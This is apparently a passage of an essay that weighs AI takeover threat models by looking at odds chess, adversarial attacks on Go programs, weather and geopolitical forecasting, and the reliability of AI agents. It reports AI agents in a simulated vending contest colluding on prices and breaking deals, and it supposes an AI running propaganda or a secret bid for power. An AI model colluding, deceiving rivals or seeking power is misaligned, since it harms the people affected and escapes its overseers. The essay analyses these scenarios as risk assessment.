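In a discussion under Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, contributors explain that the neural networks for odds chess were each trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games. In each game, a Leela network started without some of its pieces and played against another network that imitated human play. The trained network could therefore predict good moves for the side with fewer pieces and typical human replies.

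The search also had to change. An ordinary engine that looks deeper finds better replies for its opponent as well as better moves for itself. At queen odds it therefore finds an answer to every trap and stops setting them. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) solved this with an engine that examines each of the opponent's turns for a limited number of steps, then freezes the mix of replies it has found. From then on it samples the opponent's replies from that mix, however bad some of them turn out to be, and keeps improving only its own moves. Joshi tested both kinds of search at queen odds against the same opponent.

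| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Increasing search effort 25-fold made the engine lose more often when it used ordinary search, but raised its win rate from 58% to 82% when it modelled a fallible opponent. The table is strong evidence that the benefit of lookahead depends on how accurately it models the rival, and that a side short of resources gains most from knowing which mistakes its rival will make.

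The resulting moves are often objectively bad. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives examples in which Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange or sets up its pawns in ways that few people have ever faced. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that playing the best moves matters much less in odds chess than creating and maintaining tension. But this way of playing can be exploited. Lichess points out that a rock-paper-scissors player who always throws paper to beat someone fond of rock will lose to scissors. An opponent as good as Leela would probably punish the knight retreat.

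These engines soon overtook the older ones. In 2024 a specialised network scored 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The best earlier result against grandmasters at that speed was the engine Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, played 16 fast games against Leela at knight odds and lost 14–2, winning the first game and drawing two. Other players from the world's top 50 had done worse against the same version, scoring 4% without a win in 80 games, according to Kaufman (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*. Nakamura then tried rook odds and lost 9.5–4.5, as Restrepo (2025) records in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference. He drew a match at queen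 odds in which each player had one minute per game.

In titotal's 2023 experiment, an amateur rated 1100 beat Stockfish nine times in ten with an extra queen. A player now needs nearly the strength of an international master just to break even with Leela at queen odds in fast games. Differences in thinking time explain some of this gap, but much of it came from adapting Leela's training and search to a particular kind of opponent. A safe margin of resources estimated from titotal's games would therefore have been much too low.

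### More time to think

Nakamura's matches at knight and rook odds were blitz, with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move. Kaufman thought ten minutes plus five seconds per move would make knight odds about even for him. Slower games support the general point that more time helps the human.

The table gives several results in points, with half a point for a draw. The first number under "Time" is minutes for the whole game and the second is seconds added per move.

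| Human side | Leela's handicap | Time | Score (Leela–human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | Classical | 3.5–4.5 |
| Players in the world top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3+2 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

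Caruana's games and Benjamin's match both took place in January 2025, according to the discussion in Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Benjamin, a grandmaster rated much lower than Caruana, narrowly beat Leela at knight odds with hours to think. Caruana got half a point from nine games at the same handicap.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes the best test of rook odds at slow speed, held at a chess club in Jerusalem in November 2025. The organisers offered prize money so that the players would take the games seriously. Leela moved at blitz speed throughout and played up to 12 opponents at once on one home computer. It won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5.

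That corresponds to a rating of about 2321, compared with 2909 for Leela's blitz games at rook odds against top-50 players. Part of this gap of about 600 points would be expected even without the handicap, because people also play much better with more time in ordinary chess, by around 500 points on the usual estimates. Also, many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers or in their early twenties, and their official ratings probably lagged behind their real strength.

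The human players with an extra rook won only when they scored at least 97% on Lichess's accuracy scale, which compares a player's moves with Stockfish's. Some lost with over 90%. Leela's wins rarely began with an obvious blunder by its opponent. It usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious human error made the game close, and then won through further small errors. Branwen's phrase about winning one slightly superior move at a time describes these games well, although he argued that Go would show the effect better than chess.

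In 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with three minutes plus one second per move. Only Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, succeeded, and he had a losing record on his first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second per move helped a great deal. The organisers removed that second for the next challenge, in which Leela would start without either knight, because an international master had just beaten the engine convincingly with the extra time.

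A real rival might have months to consider an important decision, which is closer to the Jerusalem games than to blitz. But Leela scored 71% without a rook in those games while taking only a second or two per move, almost none of the extra time available.

Some handicaps are too large for Leela to overcome. In a discussion under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating it within nine tries when it started without its bishops and knights. That left Leela with a queen and two rooks, and after a few exchanges it had so few possible moves that the beginner could check each one for danger. The online statistics may also overstate the engine's strength, since the post's author won somewhat more often than the statistics predicted.

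It is harder to tell whether Branwen was right about Go, because a handicap in Go is a number of extra stones at the start, and their value is hard to compare with that of a rook. Ke Jie lost to the program Fine Art in 2018 despite starting with two extra stones, but weaker players often take many more.

### The trick that beats superhuman Go programs

A player who is better on average can still have a weakness that an opponent can exploit in every game. In 2022 and 2023, a team including Tony Wang and Adam Gleave looked for such a weakness in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. They trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against a version that searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

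The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by letting KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. Then it slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and losing so many stones decides the game. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs.

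More lookahead helped KataGo only a little. The attacker still won roughly 70% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The network misjudged rings of stones in most of the futures it examined, so searching more futures repeated the same mistake. This is a very pure example of the common shock from the simple models, and it shows how a much weaker rival could beat a superhuman planner every time.

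The attackers could play millions of games against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats. A rival in the real world might lack this advantage. A government facing an AI system, for example, would need a copy of the system to test.

The weakness has proved difficult to repair. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: examples of the trick that KataGo's developers had already added to its training, further training through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a program built on a different kind of neural network. The defences gave some protection against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, winning roughly 80% to 90% of games, mostly with new variations on the ring. The study left the general problem unsolved, even though Go has simple rules and KataGo had practised it millions of times.

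### How long an edge takes to show in poker

Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so a large difference in skill shows within a few games. In poker, luck can obscure that difference for much longer. In January 2017 the program Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. Each hand starts with two compulsory bets, the larger of which is called the big blind. Libratus won by an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals would consider a huge margin.

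The advantage is only 0.147 big blinds per hand, while luck typically moves the result of a hand by about 15. Under the normal approximation from the simple models, a player with that advantage would be ahead about 54% of the time after 100 hands and about 62% after 1,000, and would need about 17,000 hands to reach 90%.

Claudico, an earlier program from the same university, lost to professionals in 2015 by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. By the same calculation, an equally good player would do at least that badly by chance about 4% of the time, so even a match that long left a little doubt about who was better.

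Libratus won without modelling its opponents' weaknesses, which makes it almost the opposite of Leela at odds. Its designers aimed for a strategy that nobody could exploit, and the program recalculated the later part of each hand in more detail as the hand went on. The professionals compared notes every evening and looked for holes in its play. Each night the program improved its responses to the bets that had exposed the most promising holes, so the professionals' discoveries soon stopped working. Unlike KataGo's attackers, whose opponent stayed the same from one game to the next, they had to look for new weaknesses each day.

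## How far ahead people and machines can forecast

A chess program can calculate exactly how each move will change the board. Outside games, a planner has to forecast, and an AI can look further ahead than its rival only where better forecasts are still possible. Weather is the best field for measuring how much forecasts can still improve, because forecasters have checked their predictions against the outcome every day for decades.

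### A day per decade

In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been gaining about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. They call the revolution quiet because it came from years of small improvements in data, computing and methods, with very few breakthroughs in physics.

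Zhang and Emanuel (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, used very detailed global models to estimate how much further forecasts could improve if the starting data were nearly perfect. Skilful forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics reached about 10 days. Cutting the error in the starting data to a tenth would extend that by up to 5 days, though by much less for thunderstorms and other small events. By the horizon formula, a gain of 5 days means that errors double about every day and a half. At the historical pace, gaining those 5 days would take half a century.

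In Penn State's *Predictability limit*, Zhang puts the ultimate limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks on average. The umbrella firm already plans up to that limit, because it orders for the next two weeks.

The limit also depends on what the forecaster wants to know. Bauer and colleagues give these rough figures.

| What the forecast covers | How far ahead it can reach |
|---|---|
| Small-scale events | Hours to days |
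| High-impact weather | 1–2 weeks |
| Large-scale weather patterns | About a month |
| Unusual conditions in the global circulation | About a season |

The longer forecasts contain much less detail. A seasonal forecast predicts only whether an average over a large area and many weeks will be above or below normal.

### A test of the two-week limit

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they searched for the starting state that would have produced the best forecast. They ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, calculated how much each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeated this many times, beginning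 with two-day forecasts and gradually lengthening them.

The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, yet they cut the average ten-day error by 86%. The smallest reduction for any starting time was 77%. In a subset of 61 forecasts tuned over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the method requires knowing the outcome. The tuned starting states may also have made up for flaws in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting states into a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the four-day error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

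They tried to separate the two explanations in a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). Adjusting only GraphCast itself improved the forecasts by a similar amount, so a better fit doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both at once, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of the remaining corrections were real.

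In physics-based simulations, the tiniest errors grow fastest, which causes the fixed horizon that Palmer describes. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack this effect because their training data leave out small, fast processes, which is a deeper problem with using an AI model for this test. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that move forward 24 hours or 1 hour at a time. Tiny errors grow slowly in the 24-hour version, whose forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days, and much faster in the 1-hour version, whose forecasts are useful for only 2 days.

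A model that lacks the effect can't show that the real atmosphere lacks it. Vonich and Hakim reply that their tuned forecasts followed the real atmosphere, not another run of the same model, so small-scale errors may have only a weak influence on large-scale weather. Even if they are right, an AI couldn't benefit from this until someone finds a way to identify the better starting state before the weather happens.

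Hassanzadeh and colleagues also found that leaving out data can improve a forecast. They trained AI models on a simple system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Models that saw only coarse data on the slow variables forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than models that saw everything. Errors in the slow variables also grew about eight times more slowly. The coarse models had learned the average effect of the fast variables without having to track them. A planner can therefore see further ahead by choosing what to ignore than by measuring everything better, much as it can by choosing a plan whose errors grow slowly.

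### What AI has added to weather forecasting

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts alongside its physics-based ones in 2025. The AI model's errors are typically 5–15% lower, as Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025*, and its rain forecasts stay accurate for half a day to a day longer. With Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), a three-day tropical cyclone forecast is as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would have taken a decade at the pace of the past 20 years.

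Google's newest weather model produces a forecast every hour from live satellite images, whereas the physics-based data behind most AI models arrive six hours late. The model is also the most accurate global weather model in Brightband's independent live tests, according to Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026). A planner that replans often could benefit as much from the fresher data as from the extra accuracy.

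The gains are less secure in dangerous weather. *AIの台風予報は、どこまで頼りになるか* (中村, 2026) describes the University at Albany's independent test of an older version of Google's cyclone model on storms from June 2022 to May 2026. The model's average error in wind strength was smaller than that of the American hurricane model at every lead time from one to five days. But it tended to predict storms that were too weak, especially at longer lead times, and the true wind speed fell outside its stated range more often than it should have. A planner who trusted those ranges would stake too much, like an overconfident gambler. AI models have also performed poorly on extremes unlike anything in their training data, and an attempt to overpower a state would involve many unprecedented situations.

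The gains are smaller beyond two weeks. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine leading AI models forward for a year. Some became unstable, some drifted and some lost the seasonal cycle. Models built for longer ranges do better. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces an experimental model that matches the centre's physics-based forecasts from week two to week six. It also predicts one part of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a pattern of tropical storms that moves around the globe, about eight days further ahead. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather, and it beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on several measures in weeks five and six.

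These forecasts can only indicate that some conditions are more likely than usual. On 29 November 2026, ECMWF's new model predicted that most of Europe would be about 1 °C warmer than normal in Christmas week. That might help an energy company decide how much gas to buy, but nobody could use it to predict whether it would rain on Christmas Eve.

The best AI has gained about a day in the range where weather forecasts were already good. That day can matter a lot to someone in the path of a hurricane. But it is a fragile lead over a rival, because Google has released its cyclone model for anyone to use.

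### Experts and the five-year fade

The closest equivalent to the daily weather record in human affairs is Philip Tetlock's collection of forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics, which he began in the 1980s. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts five years ahead.

Some things change slowly enough that people can forecast them further ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would move over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

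This mildly supports the steady-advantage argument, since it suggests that when knowledge does give an edge, the edge can last for many years. But both subjects were chosen because change in them is rare, so a forecaster who always predicts no change will usually be right.

### Slow averages and single events

A simple model shows why the speed of change matters so much. Suppose that each year a quantity keeps a fraction φ of its distance from normal, and the rest of its movement is unpredictable noise. The share of its variation that a forecaster can explain h years ahead is then

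$$R^2 = \varphi^{2h}$$

If φ is 0.98, the forecaster can explain 82% of the variation 5 years ahead and 36% of it 25 years ahead. If φ is 0.6, the share falls to 36% after one year and below 1% after 5 years. Measuring today's value more precisely can't improve these figures, because the rest of the variation comes from noise that hasn't happened yet.

Population is an example of a quantity that changes slowly. Everyone who will be 40 in 2060 has already been born, so a government can plan pensions for that year with some confidence, even though it can't predict who will win that year's election. But a rival can read the same population tables, and neither side can reliably forecast single events far in the future.

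Averaging over many people helps a forecast only if they decide separately. If each of 10,000 customers has an independent 30% chance of buying an umbrella, the total will usually be within about 90 of 3,000, even though nobody can predict which customers will buy. When people copy one another, a few early choices can determine the total.

In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread through this kind of copying. They had a huge amount of data about the posts, the people who wrote them and how those people's earlier posts had done, but their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated posts spreading through a similar network, where they could know everything. Better predictions were possible in principle, but even slight uncertainty about each post's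 quality greatly reduced the best accuracy any model could reach.

An AI planning a propaganda campaign would face the same limit in predicting how far any one message would spread. But it could send thousands of messages and keep repeating the ones that spread, which is another form of replanning and needs little foresight. Newer AI might predict better than the 2016 models, but the simulations suggest that better software alone wouldn't remove most of the uncertainty.

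### AI against the best human forecasters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the limit of how well geopolitical events such as elections can be forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at this task, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect this because they think most of the error in both tasks comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can reduce.

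In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) writes that he usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but has never found a decisive argument against this prediction. He considers it a good test. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research.

AI can now probably forecast as well as people with outstanding forecasting records, at least on short-range questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, the best language model on ForecastBench, which compares AI with these forecasters, still had an average error score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, has since concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the two are probably level.

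The forecasting website Metaculus has run a contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. In 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026 they led by 0.26, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

Metaculus scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 1.22 times the probability the bots gave it. If the two teams had bet against each other like the traders in Blume and Easley's rain example, the professionals' wealth relative to the bots' would have doubled about every 3.5 questions. With a lead of 0.26 points, doubling would take about 270 questions, even if the lead were real.

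AI systems also took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that summer's cup at 15%. A single cup is weak evidence because it has only about fifty questions. Alexander notes that only two of the ten best people in the spring were in the top ten again midway through the summer, and that an AI from the company Preseen fell from third to 40th.

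Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since a tie isn't meaningful outperformance. The professionals' lead was already about as small in spring 2026 as in summer, so the bots caught up within a year and then failed to pull ahead for one season. This is consistent with a ceiling near the human level, but with so few questions it could also be noise. Another year of results should be much better evidence than argument.

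### Beating the market price

For some questions, ForecastBench's human and AI forecasters can see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. On these questions at least, the market price seems to be close to the best forecast anyone can make.

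Some market prices are easier to beat. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is nearly 16 doublings, or about one every two weeks. Alexander suggests that much of the advantage comes from speed and diligence, because an AI can research and bet on hundreds of markets a week, while a person needs hours to find and study one.

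This may be the clearest real example of small advantages compounding. It has many rounds, quick results and gains the AI can reinvest, and it doesn't require better judgement than the best people have. It also shows how such growth can end. When Alexander asked whether the AI could multiply its money by the same factor again, the founder said it couldn't. It had already taken most of the easy money, and other people's AIs had begun to compete for the rest.

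### Questions that take years to answer

None of these contests shows how well AI can forecast events years ahead. Typical questions in the spring 2026 round were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file by mid-March to go public. A decade-long takeover would depend on forecasts that look much further ahead than any that have been tested.

The few long-range forecasts that AI systems have published cannot be scored yet. Alexander asked two specialised AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. They put the chance at 7% and 8.8%, and a person with an outstanding record put it at 5–10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though all three could be wrong. Even if their forecasts are accurate, none of them has an edge over the others.

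Alexander also asked the AIs how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by technical checks on data centres. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, whose allies are working for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside the range where these systems had been shown to forecast well. He admits that this looks bad, because he had just complained that other people would ignore AI forecasts they disliked. His doubt is still reasonable, because skill on questions that resolve in three months may not carry over to ones that resolve in fifteen years.

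Better evidence will come slowly. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists experts' and AI systems' probabilities for the same events side by side and lets readers sort them by how far away the event is. Once enough of the outcomes are known, readers can compare how quickly each group's accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. But a fair test of ten-year forecasts takes ten years, and by then the AI that made them will be out of date. Testing today's AI on past events doesn't solve the problem, since its training data may include the outcomes.

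### From forecasts to actions

Even perfect scores in these contests wouldn't show that an AI could choose good actions. Forecasters estimate what will happen, but a planner needs to know what would happen under each action it could take, and only the outcome of the action it chooses can be observed.

A forecast of what will happen if a choice is made can be a poor guide to the effect of the choice itself. Alexander gives an example in which the Democrats are choosing between Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as their presidential candidate. An AI might give Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Newsom a 50% chance, perhaps because the party would pick a socialist only during an economic crisis, when voters would be likely to reject the Republicans anyway. Newsom might still be the stronger candidate in any given situation, so a party that followed the forecast would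 choose the wrong person. In response to a draft of Alexander's essay, FutureSearch, one of the companies whose AI he tested, added forecasts that try to isolate the effect of the choice. These are much harder to score, because nobody sees how the other candidate would have done.

A better forecast may also make no difference to the decision. Suppose the umbrella firm and its competitor should each order extra stock whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. The true chance is 60%, which the firm knows, while its competitor thinks it is 52%. Both would place the same order, even though over many such weeks the firm's forecasts would lead by about 1.3 points per question on Metaculus's scale, five times the professionals' lead over the bots.

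## How well AI agents keep long plans on course

A forecaster answers one question at a time, but a planner carries out many actions in order, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. A side with slightly worse forecasts may still win if it makes fewer of these mistakes. The best evidence about them comes from *AI agents*, language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

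### How reliability multiplies

Suppose every step of a task has to succeed, and an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It finishes n steps with probability pⁿ, so the number of steps it can finish with probability s is

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has even odds of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has even odds of finishing 693 steps. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage, so once accuracy is high, tiny improvements let it finish much longer tasks.

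Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make AI progress look slower than it is. A rise in accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it raises the chance of completing a 500-step task from under 1% to 61%. A rival that was slightly less accurate at each step could fail at almost every task of that length.

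By the same arithmetic, the agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can attempt only 10 steps if it needs a 99% chance of finishing.

But the formula assumes that one failed step ends the plan, so these numbers matter most for long plans without fallbacks. When the umbrella firm orders badly one week, it loses some customers and orders again on Monday. An agent that made the right decision 99% of the time would be formidable in a contest made of separate rounds.

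### Errors that breed errors

Real agents don't have a constant error rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of many five-letter words, each with a number. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model already had the plan and all the facts, so it could fail only in carrying out the plan.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, when answering without reasoning first, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

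Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of past answers to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. For very large models, length had little effect on accuracy, but errors still reduced it. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and the most probable continuation of a text full of errors is another error.

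That is bad for a long plan, because an early slip makes every later step less reliable. But models trained to reason before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the old answers from the record also helped, which amounts to a kind of replanning from the current state without the history of how the agent got there.

Reasoning first also let models do far more additions in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, the formula implies that Gemini was right 99.81% of the time per step and GPT-5 99.99%. With that difference of less than 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5 could handle a task 18 times longer than Gemini could. All of these models are from 2025. Adding up numbers is also much simpler than running a company, where an agent has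 to decide what the steps are as well as carry them out.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a similar pattern in more realistic work. He used data from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, mostly on software tasks. METR times skilled people on each task, then estimates an AI's 50% *time horizon*, the length of task at which the AI succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person.

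Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. If H is the agent's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

The time horizon is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The half-life model also predicts that the horizon for 80% success is about a third of the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, which is about a quarter.

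A constant failure rate would suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, which is much more often than a constant failure rate would predict. People may be better at noticing and repairing errors, but Ord points out that pooling results from people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

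Later data fit the model less well, and Ord abandoned it in 2026. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes Ord's new conclusion that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". That would help with long plans, because an agent that got through the early stages would become less likely to fail. But Zhao argues that METR's curves can't show whether this happens.

An AI agent can appear to get steadier over a long task because some tasks are easier than others of the same length. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 5% chance in each hour of an easy one, and half the tasks are hard. Its overall failure rate is 27.5% in the first hour. By the fifth hour it has failed most of the hard tasks, so its failure rate on the tasks still running is about 8%, even though no task has become easier.

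Tasks that take people similar amounts of time can differ widely in how reliably an AI completes them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and always failed on another third.

Zhao solves this by looking at repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice in a row on one task is exactly as hard as succeeding once on a task twice as long. If agents instead become less likely to fail as they work through a task, the second half of the longer task should be easier than a fresh start, so succeeding twice on the shorter task should be harder than completing the longer task once.

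The data do not support the idea that agents get steadier as a task goes on. In METR's older results, all five leading models found it easier to succeed twice at a task than to complete one task twice as long. This could mean that agents become less reliable as a task goes on, or only that the time people need is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI. In METR's newer results, which was easier depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao suggests settling the question by testing the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.

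### Twenty-seven hours

In November 2026, METR put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. That comparison matters more than the horizon to whether an AI could win through steadier planning, because the AI only needs to be more reliable than its rival.

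In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a critique of an earlier version of METR's graph, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours at 80%.

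METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The table shows what two simple models predict for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. The first is Ord's original model, which has a constant failure rate. The second has a failure rate that falls as tasks get longer, and uses the steepest fall Zhao cites for leading AI models.

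| Success rate required | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, falling failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

A falling failure rate makes an agent less dependable on short tasks but more likely to succeed at very long ones. On a 108-hour task, four times its horizon, the agent would succeed 20% of the time, compared with 6% if the rate were constant. A 20% chance might be enough for an AI with many attempts, but the bottom row would matter more for one that had to succeed the first time.

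Marcus is right that 27 hours is a poor guide to what an agent can do dependably. But the length of task an agent can do dependably should grow as quickly as the headline figure, since METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. If agents fail at a constant rate, the task length they can complete 99% of the time would have to double about six times to reach 27 hours. That would take 22 months at the current pace, or more than three and a half years at the seven-month doubling time METR measured in early 2025.

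An AI may not need long horizons if it can break its work into separate pieces. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because an agent could solve them in any order or in parallel. The umbrella firm's weekly orders are more like these maths problems than like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem. A secret bid for power would probably be more like debugging, because each step would depend on what earlier steps had changed and who had noticed.

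### A simulated year in business

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep making sensible decisions for a long time. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to take advantage of it, and some deliveries arrive late. Each model's score is its average over five runs.

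In a recent version, three agents ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street and could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began coordinating prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

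This is the closest anyone has come to testing the umbrella trade. It has many rounds, gains the agent can reinvest, and rivals that break their promises. The results suggest that current agents can keep a simple business going for a simulated year. No people took part, so the results don't show that agents have an edge over people. An average balance can also hide a run in which the business nearly collapsed, and the steady-advantage argument depends largely on surviving bad runs.

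In a 2024 experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o ran a simulated company and outperformed its human competitors, but it lost the job sooner after sudden shocks. The same result would be expected of a chief executive who plans well for normal conditions but keeps too little in reserve. GPT-4o is far weaker than today's models, so the experiment is more useful as an example of how good average performance can hide fragility than as a measure of what AI can do now.

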